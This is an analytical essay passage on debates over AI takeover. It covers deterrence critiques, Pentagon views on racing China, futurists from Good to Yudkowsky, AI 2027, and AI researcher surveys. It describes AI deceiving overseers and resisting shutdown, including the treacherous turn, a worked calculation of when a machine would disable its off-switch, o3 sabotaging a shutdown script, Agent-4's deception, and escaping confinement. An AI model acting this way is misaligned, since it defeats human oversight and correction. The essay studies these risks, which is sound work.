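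The main objection came from three RAND strategists, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), who examined how the proposal would work between the United States and China in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a follow-up essay by one of the RAND critics, argues that the threat isn't credible because neither country could strike hard enough without nuclear weapons. Hacking a training run might set the victim back a few weeks, while bombing data centres in Virginia would start a war with a nuclear power. An American president might reasonably doubt that China would go that far.

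AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that countries can't reliably tell how close their rivals are to superintelligence. A breakthrough in training methods may cause no visible change at a data centre, whereas a missile silo shows up in satellite photographs.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a rival has twenty large AI projects and one of them is dangerous. Spies correctly identify a dangerous project 90% of the time and wrongly flag a harmless one 10% of the time. On average they will raise 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about two alarms in three will be false. A country that attacked every flagged project would mostly hit harmless ones, but if it waited for certainty it might act too late.

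The proposal also depends on the claim that the first superintelligence would bring world domination. Wildeford lists this first among the proposal's main claims in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. If Danzig is right that AI advances unevenly, there may never be a single project worth going to war over.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered the critics that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argued that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. In their view, countries will be tempted to sabotage one another anyway, and the right stabilising measures could turn that temptation into deterrence.

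This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that rejecting MAIM would make sabotage less likely, but it does little to answer the objection about credibility. Countries may well try sabotage that fails, which would create hostility without restraining their rivals. That is close to the instability Mitre and Predd warn about, and it could lead to the same kind of crisis as the hunt for missile launchers.

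### The fear of coming second

The people who run the American armed forces see losing the AI race as the greater danger. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, with support from other AI executives. The Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, then told Politico that winning the race and staying ahead was probably among the most important things the United States had to do, for military and economic reasons. He called it a race the country could not lose, according to the Hungarian newspaper Népszava.

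Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, rejected a slowdown on 23 September, hours before Xi was due to arrive in the United States. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reports that he accepted that every technology has risks but said "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". Stanley said perhaps 80,000 of the department's people had used AI before it introduced its own platform. The title of Graham's (2026) report on the same remarks, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, suggests how fast the department is moving.

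Meink also has plans that depend on the technology. ExecutiveGov's *Troy Meink on Air Force's Crewed-Uncrewed Force Design* reports that he wants at least 500 autonomous aircraft to fly alongside crewed fighters by 2032, another 500 cheaper uncrewed aircraft, and thousands of autonomous one-way attack weapons for special forces.

The case for racing starts with the American lead over China, which Michael had put at six to twelve months in May. If the United States alone stopped for a year, it would lose that lead. A hostile government with better AI might then break into American networks at will. Unlike an AI takeover, this threat requires no new theory about machines' goals, because states have used military advantages against one another throughout history.

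But "unilateral disarmament" describes only part of what Stanley was arguing against. Senator Bernie Sanders, who introduced a bill that day to pause advanced AI development, also wanted Trump and Xi to negotiate an international agreement. Stanley's objection to an American pause is strong if China would ignore it, but weak if each country could check that the other had paused too. Checking would be difficult for the same reasons that make MAIM difficult. At the 2017 workshops, several AI researchers suggested controlling the few factories that make advanced chips, though many other participants doubted that this would work.

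Michael's own evidence also slightly weakens the case for racing. He told the senators that Chinese developers copy American models for a fraction of the cost and remove their safeguards. If so, each American advance also helps China, so racing faster gains the United States less than it seems to.

Above all, the argument assumes that the winner stays in control of what it has built, which Aguirre denies. Senator Richard Blumenthal criticised the Pentagon along these lines, saying that a runaway AI that breaks into websites and damages systems threatens the Pentagon as much as any other organisation. President Trump answered by asserting the disputed point, that advanced AI will remain under human control.

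Some hawks on China share part of this concern. A security analyst with fifty years' experience wrote in Fox News that the United States is right to race China on AI but may build the machinery of an authoritarian state along the way. He feared that thousands of small decisions made for the sake of speed would move authority from officials and courts to systems that nobody voted for and nobody fully understands. This resembles the passive loss of control that some AI researchers describe, though he doesn't call it an AI takeover.

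### Officers who have warned about the machines themselves

A few senior officers have talked about uncontrollable machines. General Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking officer in the US armed forces, spoke in 2016 of a "Terminator conundrum", the question of what happens when a machine that can kill also has artificial intelligence. In 2017 he told senators that the military should keep its ethical rules to avoid unleashing "a set of robots that we don't know how to control". Selva was talking about weapons that choose their own targets. Such a weapon could kill many people by mistake, but it could run out of fuel within hours, so he was warning about a loss of control much smaller than a takeover.

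Admiral Mike Mullen, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff from 2007 to 2011, went further and signed the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. He is probably the most senior American officer to support such a ban, though his signature doesn't show how likely he thinks a takeover is.

The most famous military story about a drone turning on its operator is false. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led AI testing for the US Air Force, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites. The operator sometimes refused permission to attack, so the drone killed the operator. After its trainers taught it not to do that, it destroyed the tower the operator used to communicate with it. Newspapers around the world reported that the Air Force had run this simulation. Hamilton then said he had misspoken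 and was describing a thought experiment, and the Air Force denied running any such simulation.

The story still illustrates a real design problem. Suppose the drone gets 10 points for each site it destroys, and the operator forbids three attacks out of ten. It scores 70 with the operator and 100 without. Its designers could also award 10 points each time it obeys an order to hold fire, which would remove the reason to attack the operator. But if they set that award slightly too high, the drone would score more by provoking such orders. Hamilton said the Air Force didn't need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. His claim is a reasonable warning to designers, but it isn't evidence that a military drone has ever behaved this way.

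Some Chinese military writers have expected combat to become too fast for human minds, so that commanders would have to leave much of the fighting to machines. *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), by Elsa Kania, an analyst of the Chinese armed forces, describes their views. The "singularity" in the title refers to the speed of battle, not to machines ruling people, and most of these writers wanted China to reach that point before its rivals.

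Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for a 2024 report and found that Chinese defence experts also worried about unreliable systems and about AI making escalation harder to control. The Communist Party insists on absolute command of the army, which gives it a strong reason not to hand decisions to software. But it might do so anyway if it feared defeat more than delegation, and so might the Pentagon.

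None of this shows what officers in general believe. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and researcher, has surveyed officers at American war colleges, but he asked how much they would trust AI in warfare under different kinds of supervision. No survey seems to have asked a representative group of officers how likely they think an AI takeover is.

RAND's workshops came a little closer to discussing AI takeover. Geist and Lohn write that the experts dismissed the "Hollywood nightmare" of malevolent AI destroying humanity with nuclear weapons. But they also describe one group, the Alarmists, who thought superintelligence was inevitable eventually and likely to destroy humanity, and another, the Complacents, who thought it was unlikely to exist and probably safer than people if it did. The report set superintelligence aside mainly because it would make nuclear strategy irrelevant, since nuclear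 strikes would be only one of many ways for a hostile system to kill everyone. RAND invited the participants rather than sampling them, and the AI engineers among them were probably more interested in safety than most of their colleagues. The workshops also took place more than five years before ChatGPT came out.

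## What have futurists predicted about machines and human control?

Futurists have focused on superintelligence, which RAND's workshops set aside, and most of them assume the first step of the argument for AI takeover. They disagree about whether machines would then replace people, merge with them, lead them to fight one another, or kill them as a side effect of something else.

The idea that machines might take control dates from the early days of computing. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on German codes during the war, gave an argument for it.

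### Good's intelligence explosion

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned like this:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, in an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.
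5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last thing people have to invent, as long as it is "docile enough" to explain how they can control it.

Much of Good's argument follows from his definition of an ultraintelligent machine. A machine that outperforms everyone at every intellectual task also outperforms them at designing machines, but Good still had to show that somebody could build one. He thought that if a machine of ordinary human ability were possible, an ultraintelligent one would probably cost only twice as much. This was a generous guess, since two ordinary physicists working together can't do what Einstein did.

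People who quote Good usually leave out his condition that the machine be docile, as the film-maker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. The condition is strange because Good expected people to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself. A machine that was not docile could give them false advice that they would struggle to check, so they could trust the advice only if they had already solved the problem of control. Six years earlier, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) had given designers more responsibility. He wrote that the explosion could lead to utopia or extermination, and that the important thing was to give machines "the aim of serving human beings".

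Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. By 1998 he had changed his mind. In a biographical note from that year, which Barrat found among Good's papers, he suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings. He had not changed his view of the technology, but he now worried about the fourth step, whether people would stop the machines.

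### Why Vinge thought confinement would fail

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity because he thought nobody could foresee what came after it.

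The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested keeping such a machine behind physical barriers, or building rules into it, and using only its results. Vinge thought both methods would fail. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do, so that ten years for the prisoner would feel like about five minutes to the masters. In that time, Vinge argued, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also set the prisoner free. He expected that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine noticeably less able, so competition would favour the dangerous models. He also thought that laws against building the machines would only ensure that somebody else got them first.

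The story about the house assumes that the machine wants to leave. It also assumes that the machine's speed makes up for its ignorance, though a machine that knows little about the people confining it has to wait for their slow replies to learn more. But people who never act on the machine's advice get no benefit from it, and they take a risk each time they follow that advice. AI companies have mostly not tried to confine their systems, for the commercial reasons that Gregory Stock gave.

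Vinge did not think disaster was certain. He listed human extinction as one possibility and suggested that it might be worse if machines treated people as people treat animals. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, he still called the Singularity the most likely non-disastrous future. He died in 2024, six years before the end of the range he had predicted for its arrival.

### Replacement: Moravec and Lovelock

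Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected machines to succeed humanity and saw this as natural. He called them "children of our minds", according to The Futurist (1999).

Moravec (1994), in *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, predicted that robots would have the brainpower of reptiles by 2010, learn like mammals by 2020, model the world like primates by 2030 and reason like humans by 2040. Each generation would need about thirty times the computing power of the one before. He based the figure for human-level robots on the retina. He estimated that matching the retina would take a billion computations a second, and that matching the whole brain would take about ten thousand times as many.

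Moravec predicted that robots would run all of industry and people would live on pensions paid from taxes on robot companies, with the retirement age falling "towards birth". He expected people to stay in charge by keeping the vote for themselves and denying it to machines. Legislators would also write the law into the companies' software, so that a robot company would want to obey it and would be "happy to die" to stay legal. If a company broke the law anyway, the law-abiding ones would combine against it.

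His later book *Robot* is bleaker. In a passage that the computer scientist Bill Joy quotes, Moravec recalls that northern mammals wiped out nearly all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years of a land bridge joining the Americas. He argues that in a completely free market, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live. Suppose a field earns $1,000 a year growing wheat and would earn $100,000 a year under a robot factory's solar panels. The owner sells to the factory, and the price of bread rises slightly. If enough owners do the same, people can no longer afford food and starve, even though nobody has attacked them.

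Moravec thought that taxes and laws could prevent this, perhaps for a long time. But the robot companies would have to keep obeying laws that cost them money, and voters would have to check software written by minds much better than their own. He avoids the second step, unintended aims, by assuming that engineers can build in the right ones.

James Lovelock developed the Gaia theory, which holds that living things help to keep the Earth habitable. When he was nearly 100, he predicted that electronic beings, which he called cyborgs, would become thousands and then millions of times more intelligent than people (Lovelock, 2020, *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs*). They would see us roughly as we see plants, and might put live humans on show as Kew Gardens does with plants. But he saw no reason for a war, because the cyborgs would need living things to keep the planet cool.

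Lovelock's argument that machines will need living things to keep the planet cool is a better case for the survival of forests and plankton than of people, who are currently heating it. Machines that intelligent might also find another way to cool the planet, and Lovelock says only that they will need us "initially at least". He describes people losing power but not going extinct, and wrote that they should feel proud of this as well as sad.

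### Merger: Kurzweil

The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects people to merge with intelligent machines. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicted that machines would match human intelligence by 2029 and that people would enormously multiply their own intelligence by merging with them by 2045. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He expects microscopic robots to connect the outer layer of the brain to remote computers during the 2030s.

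Kurzweil expects AI to be part of humanity by the time it is strong enough to overpower people, so there would be no separate machine side to fight. People already use their phones for some of their remembering and navigating, and he sees connecting the brain to AI as a closer version of the same thing.

By his own dates, though, machines would match people in 2029 and the connections would arrive several years later, so people and machines would still be separate when a takeover first became possible. Vinge had already noted that adding a fast connection to an adult brain is far harder than replacing a damaged connection. A merged person might not stay in charge either. If the electronic part did 99.9% of the thinking, the original brain would have very little influence.

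Vinge had also hoped that merging people with machines would be safer than building separate machines, but he came to doubt it. He thought a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced human, because evolution has left people with a deadly attitude to competition. One of his reviewers added that enhancing a few individuals would create a sinister elite.

Kurzweil, the best-known optimist in the field, has never claimed that the future is safe. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, quotes him as giving humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", which could mean a risk of more than 40%.

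### Conflict: de Garis and Del Monte

Hugo de Garis, who worked on artificial brains in Japan, the United States and China, expected people to go to war with one another over intelligent machines before any machine attacked them. He thought the war would come late this century and kill billions. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he calls godlike machines "artilects", short for artificial intellects. People he calls Cosmists want to build them, almost as a religious duty. Terrans consider the risk to humanity unacceptable, and some of them are prepared to kill to stop artilects being built. The argument becomes bitter as household machines grow cleverer. The Terrans conclude that they must strike before the machines are too strong, and the Cosmists come to expect an attack.

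He got that figure by extending the rising death tolls of major wars since Napoleon. This is poor evidence, because no war since 1945 has killed nearly as many people as the Second World War, although weapons have become far more destructive. His reasoning about striking first is stronger. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reason similarly when they expect countries to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project before it succeeds. But the camps he predicted have not formed. In 2026 some of the people calling for a slowdown ran the companies building the technology, and many opponents of AI were worried about jobs. De Garis leaned towards the Cosmists, though he dreaded the war.

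Louis Del Monte, a physicist who developed microelectronics at IBM and Honeywell, thought machines might start a conflict with humans. In 2014 he told Business Insider that machines would replace humans as the top species by about 2045. He feared they would see us the way we see harmful insects, because people start wars, write computer viruses and own enough weapons to destroy the world.

Del Monte pointed to a 2009 Swiss experiment in which small robots searched for "food" and gave off light that others could follow. The researchers repeatedly copied and varied the programs of the highest-scoring robots. After many generations, most robots had stopped shining their lights near the food. This shows that competition can produce concealment in machines that have no desires. It supports the second step a little, but gives no reason to think machines would come to see people as pests.

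In *Genius Weapons* (2018), Del Monte asked whether people could keep control of weapons with AI smarter than humans. This worry is more practical because armed forces would have given the machines the means to act.

### Disaster by default: Joy and Bostrom

Things could go wrong even if nobody wants a war or a successor to humanity. Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, became alarmed after meeting Kurzweil in 1998. He argued that robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines share a danger that nuclear weapons lack, because they can copy themselves. He also argued that making them takes knowledge but no rare materials.

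Joy was also disturbed by a passage in one of Kurzweil's books. It describes people losing control gradually, without any machine trying to seize power. They let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, until society is so complicated that turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". Joy then discovered that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had killed three people and seriously injured one of Joy's friends. Joy called the bombings criminally insane but saw some merit in the passage.

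Joy wanted humanity to give up the most dangerous research. He cited the American decision to abandon biological weapons, followed by the 1972 treaty, as a "shining example". But the Soviet Union signed that treaty and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Joy accepted that checking compliance would be even harder for technologies with ordinary commercial uses.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the fear systematically in *Superintelligence* (2014). He rarely makes concrete predictions, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), and in his book he mostly examines what would happen if somebody built a superintelligence without working out how to control it. He argues that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a very clever machine need not be wise or kind. His most famous example is a machine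 whose only goal is to make paperclips.

According to the thesis of instrumental convergence, an odd final goal can be dangerous because machines with very different final goals would share many instrumental ones. A final goal is something a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps achieve a final goal. Suppose one machine's goal is to prove theorems and another's is to shorten hospital queues. Both will do better with more computers and money, and neither can succeed if somebody switches it off or changes its goal. Bostrom lists preserving itself, keeping its present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving its technology and acquiring more resources as aims that almost any capable agent would share.

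An invented example shows how this could work. Finishing a task is worth 100 points to a machine, and there is a 5% chance that its operators will switch it off first, so the expected value of leaving the switch alone is 95 points. The effort of disabling the switch subtracts 1 point, so doing it successfully would be worth 99. But if there is a 10% chance that the operators notice the attempt and shut the machine down, the expected value of trying is only about 89, and the machine leaves the switch alone. Once the chance of being noticed falls below about 4%, disabling the switch becomes the better choice, even though the machine's goal hasn't changed.

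Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which a weak machine cooperates because doing so serves its goals, then stops when it is strong enough to win. Years of good behaviour would then be weak evidence of good intentions. He also thought that if one machine improved much faster than all its rivals, it might gain enough of an advantage to take over the world.

The thesis is most convincing for machines that pursue a single goal as far as possible. A system that is satisfied with a good enough result, or that has a jumble of habits learned from human writing, might have much less reason to seek power. Even so, some experiments have found that AI models resist being switched off. In 2025 the non-profit Palisade Research gave language models maths problems and warned them that a script would soon shut down their computer. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade explicitly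 told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100. The drop suggests that o3 was mostly trying to finish the task under unclear instructions.

By 2026 Bostrom still considered the danger real but gave more weight to the harm of waiting. His working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone alive will die of something without it. Considering only the interests of people who already exist, he found that even a high risk of catastrophe could be worth accepting, perhaps with a short pause near the end.

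### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky changed his mind in the opposite direction. He helped found the Singularity Institute in 2000, hoping to build a superintelligence quickly, but soon decided that one would be dangerous by default. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote with Salamon and colleagues, describes the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. The institute is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In September 2025, Yudkowsky and its president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

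Yudkowsky and Soares argue that companies grow AI systems and do not really design them. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until the system behaves well, but they don't choose what it will want. Evolution "trained" our ancestors to survive and reproduce, which gave them a taste for sugar. Their descendants then invented sweeteners with the taste but not the energy. Nobody could have predicted sucralose from the fact that evolution favours survival. In the same way, Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to want things that nobody intended, and keeping people alive is unlikely to be the best way to get them. They predict that the machine would use the Earth's matter and energy for its own purposes, and that everyone would die.

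They don't give a date. They think the outcome is easier to predict than how it will happen, just as anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water but not where each molecule will go. They want an international ban on the research, with monitoring of anyone who owns more than a handful of the most advanced chips.

In a review, the philosopher William MacAskill criticized the comparison with evolution, arguing that evolution had no foresight, whereas engineers can choose the training material, test the system in thousands of situations, look inside it and try again. He also argued that a machine whose aims are slightly wrong would not necessarily have goals that require killing people. In *Asterisk* magazine, Clara Collier objected that the book's argument depends on a sudden jump in ability, but the book gives little support for one. If systems improve gradually, she argued,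 people can learn from each one's failures before building the next.

Yudkowsky and Soares's answer to Collier is that, however gradual the progress, AI systems at some point become able to overpower humanity. They argue that engineers will until then have learned only from systems without that ability, and that their methods will have to work the first time on systems that have it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with a space probe, which engineers test thoroughly on the ground and sometimes lose anyway because they cannot reach it for repairs.

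This is a good reason to expect trouble, but it doesn't justify the certainty in the title, since some probes fail but many reach their planets. The disagreement is about how much people can learn about a dangerous system from a slightly weaker one. MacAskill thinks they can learn a lot, while Yudkowsky and Soares's argument works only if they can learn almost nothing.

### AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, which tells the story month by month:

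1. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, trains AI agents mainly to speed up its own research.
2. China steals one of its models, and neither country now dares to slow down.
3. Hundreds of thousands of copies do most of the research, faster than the staff can follow.
4. Training has rewarded the systems for getting results and seeming honest. By September 2027 the newest, Agent-4, has aims of its own, and staff find signs that it is deceiving them.
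5. The people in charge fear losing to China and keep using it.
6. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4 and not to the company.
7. The successor wins the government's trust, gets permission to build robot factories, and makes a secret deal with its Chinese counterpart.
8. In 2030 it no longer needs people and kills them with a biological weapon, leaving robots to deal with the survivors.

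In the other ending, which branches off after the fourth step, OpenBrain pauses and builds systems whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, though a small group ends up with enormous power.

RAND's main obstacle to extinction by disease is that people in isolated places would survive. The story avoids this obstacle because the robots exist before the attack, but it requires all eight events to happen. If each had an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all eight would be about 17%. Kokotajlo and his co-authors could fairly reply that they offered one detailed example and that a takeover might happen in other ways.

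The most damaging criticism of the dates in *AI 2027* came from a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal. *AI 2027* estimated how fast AI systems were becoming able to do longer tasks. In one version of its model, each doubling of task length takes 10% less time than the previous one. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months. The model therefore predicts unlimited ability in under four years, almost regardless of what AI can do today. A system that can now manage 15-minute tasks would need about 28 months to reach tasks that take a person 160 hours. A system that can manage only one-second tasks, which are 900 times shorter, would need about 39 months, just 11 months more.

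Eli Lifland, a co-author, accepted some of titotal's corrections but defended the basic idea. He argued that somebody who can do a one-year project needs few new skills to do a two-year one, so doublings should get easier. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that they get easier by 10% each time, and the predicted date depends heavily on that number. In November 2025 Kokotajlo said that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario, and that he expected the decisive developments around 2030.

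Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, criticised the scenario's ending because the machines' ability to attack grows enormously while everyone else's defences barely improve. He argued that if AI can design a perfect plague, other AI could help design air filters, rapid tests and vaccines. The scenario contains a partial answer, because by then the governments that would order these defences are taking advice from the attacker. Buterin's objection therefore depends on whether people have other AI systems that they can trust and that are nearly as capable.

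### The doubters: Kelly and Hanson

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, thinks all these stories rest on a mistaken idea of intelligence. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), he argued that intelligence is a mixture of many abilities, not a single quantity like loudness that can keep increasing, and that every mind is good at some of these abilities and bad at others. A squirrel can remember the locations of thousands of buried nuts, which no person can. He expected engineers to build many kinds of mind, each suited to its work, and saw no single scale on which machines would overtake us. He also mocked "thinkism", his name for the belief that enough thought can solve any problem. Curing a disease also takes experiments, and thinking faster doesn't make cells grow faster.

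His point about experiments is strong, because the need to run them would slow down every scenario that relies on new weapons or factories. The point about scales is weaker than it looks. The squirrel's memory does not help it stop people from cutting down the wood. To take over, machines would need to be better than us only at the abilities that bring power, and they could be worse at many others.

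Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, accepts that machines will probably surpass people but doubts that any one of them will leave the rest behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects his argument with Eliezer Yudkowsky, most of which took place in 2008. Hanson holds that progress comes from many small improvements made by many organisations, which copy, buy and sell one another's work. Farming and industry transformed the world without one village or factory conquering it. Yudkowsky replied that a few changes to the brain took our ancestors from the level of chimpanzees to spaceflight, so one project might make a similar leap.

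Even if Hanson is right, many competing machines could still push people aside, as Moravec's robot industries do without any single ruler. Hanson answers that the machines would rely on property and contracts to deal with one another and would hesitate to weaken them by robbing humans. Retired people today own a great deal and could not defend it by force, yet workers rarely propose to kill them for it. The comparison is somewhat reassuring, but workers have parents and expect to grow old themselves, which gives them reasons to be kind that machines would lack.

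### What each side would expect to see

Vinge said that if his prediction was wrong, improvements in computer hardware would level off in the early 2000s, leaving very powerful machines, but "nothing would ever 'wake up'". If he was right, automation would spread into increasingly high-level jobs. For Kurzweil to be right, healthy brains would have to be successfully connected to computers within about a decade, but by 2026 only small numbers of patients had implants that let them control a computer. De Garis would expect campaigns for and against the machines to become armed movements.

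Hanson and Yudkowsky made the clearest opposing predictions. Hanson would expect several organisations to stay close together, while Yudkowsky thought one could pull far ahead. So far the leaders have stayed fairly close. In May 2026, Emil Michael estimated that China was only six to twelve months behind the United States. But Yudkowsky expects the jump to come when AI can do AI research without people, so he can argue that his prediction has not been tested yet. Language models give each view some support. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing, as Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge would suggest, but one fairly simple method has produced systems that write, program and prove theorems, which fits Yudkowsky's view better.

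Bostrom's treacherous turn is much harder to test, because a machine that is waiting for its chance acts the same as one that is well behaved. To tell them apart, researchers would have to test the machine when it believes it is unobserved, or examine its internal workings. Finding a hidden plan would be strong evidence for his view, but finding none would count against it only as far as people trust the tools used to look.

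## What do surveys of AI researchers find?

Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, while Kelly thinks superintelligence is a myth. Knowing what AI researchers believe helps show how unusual each opinion is. The main evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which has surveyed researchers four times.

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, and wrote to around 20,000 researchers, everyone whose contact details it could find. It pays participants. AI Impacts collected its latest answers in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses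 for that round and got 2,052 replies. It then removed 472 people it had invited by mistake.

Each round included two questions about when machines would surpass people. One was about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which AI Impacts defines as machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other was about machines doing the work of every occupation better and more cheaply. The table gives the year by which respondents, taken together, saw a 50% chance of each.

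| Answers collected | Respondents | Response rate | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

### The risk of extinction or disempowerment

In 2016 AI Impacts asked respondents to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example of the worst. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a median answer of 5% for "extremely bad". The medians for the other four were 20%, 25%, 20% and 10%. The five medians add up to only 80% because the researcher in the middle on one outcome is usually not in the middle on the others.

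Most headlines come from a more specific question, about the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question sets no deadline and combines the two outcomes. It also doesn't specify that the AI must disobey anyone, so some respondents would presumably count a small group using obedient AI to subjugate everyone else permanently.

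In 2023, 1,321 people answered this question. Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. In the December 2024 round, the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

The mean is so much higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 2023 answers ranged from 0% to 70%, even with the lowest and highest 5% left out. The median was 5%, so the lower half of the answers averaged at most 5%, and the upper half must have averaged at least 27.4% for the overall mean to reach 16.2%. Many AI researchers therefore think the danger is small, while many others think it is very large, and neither the median nor the mean describes both groups.

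The median's rise from 5% to 10% in fourteen months doesn't necessarily mean that concern doubled, because medians can exaggerate a change when people answer in round numbers. If 51 of 100 researchers said 5% and 49 said 10%, the median would be 5%. If two of the 51 then switched to 10%, the median would double, but the mean would rise by only 0.1 percentage points.

Portfolio reports that when AI Impacts pooled the 1,489 answers to three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, so the median only just reached 10%. About a quarter put it at 25% or more. The mean answer to the general question rose by 2.1 percentage points. If about half the respondents saw that version, as in 2023, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about one point, so there may have been a real but modest increase.

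In a 2023 survey, 68.3% of AI researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

### How wording changes the answers

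AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. One version was general, one was limited to the next hundred years, and one was about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI.

In 2023 the median for the version about control was 10%, twice the median for the general version. But the narrower risk can't be larger, because every disaster caused by people failing to control AI is also a disaster caused by AI. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves. Psychologists have long known that people often find a specific story more believable than a vaguer one that includes it, and "inability to control" makes the story more specific.

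The version of the question with a hundred-year limit had a median answer of 5%, the same as the version with no limit. Respondents may have thought that nearly all the risk falls within those hundred years, or many of them may have paid little attention to the time limit.

The effect on dates is much larger. In the December 2024 round, the researchers' date for machines doing every occupation was 2098, 56 years after their date for machines doing every task (2042), even though a job seems to be made up of tasks and machines that could do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues found a gap of about 70 years in 2023 and don't know what explains it.

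They do suggest some possible explanations. Before answering about all occupations, respondents had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that machines would take over last. Thinking through specific jobs may make full automation seem harder. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. And although both definitions were about what would be feasible, some respondents may have been thinking about when employers would actually replace workers.

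The answers also depend on the format of the question. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents for the year in which HLMI would reach a given probability, such as 50%. It asked the others for the probability that HLMI would exist by a given year. In 2023 the first group's answers put a 50% chance 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averages the curves with equal weight for each format, and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%. The published date of 2047 was therefore a compromise between two groups who had answered logically equivalent questions.

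AI researchers' forecasts in the same survey include two dates for human-level machines, one for tasks and one for occupations, and 2042 is the earlier. The trend is more reliable than either date because AI Impacts has kept the wording almost identical between surveys. Since 2022, the date for tasks has moved 18 years earlier and the date for occupations 66 years earlier.

In a separate survey, Zhang and colleagues (2022) questioned machine-learning researchers in late 2019 for *Forecasting AI Progress* and found a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. That is close to the dates from AI Impacts' 2016 and 2022 surveys, which gives those results some support. Zhang and colleagues also found a median risk of 2% for an extremely bad outcome, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*. The gap between this figure and AI Impacts' 5% suggests that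 neither is precise.

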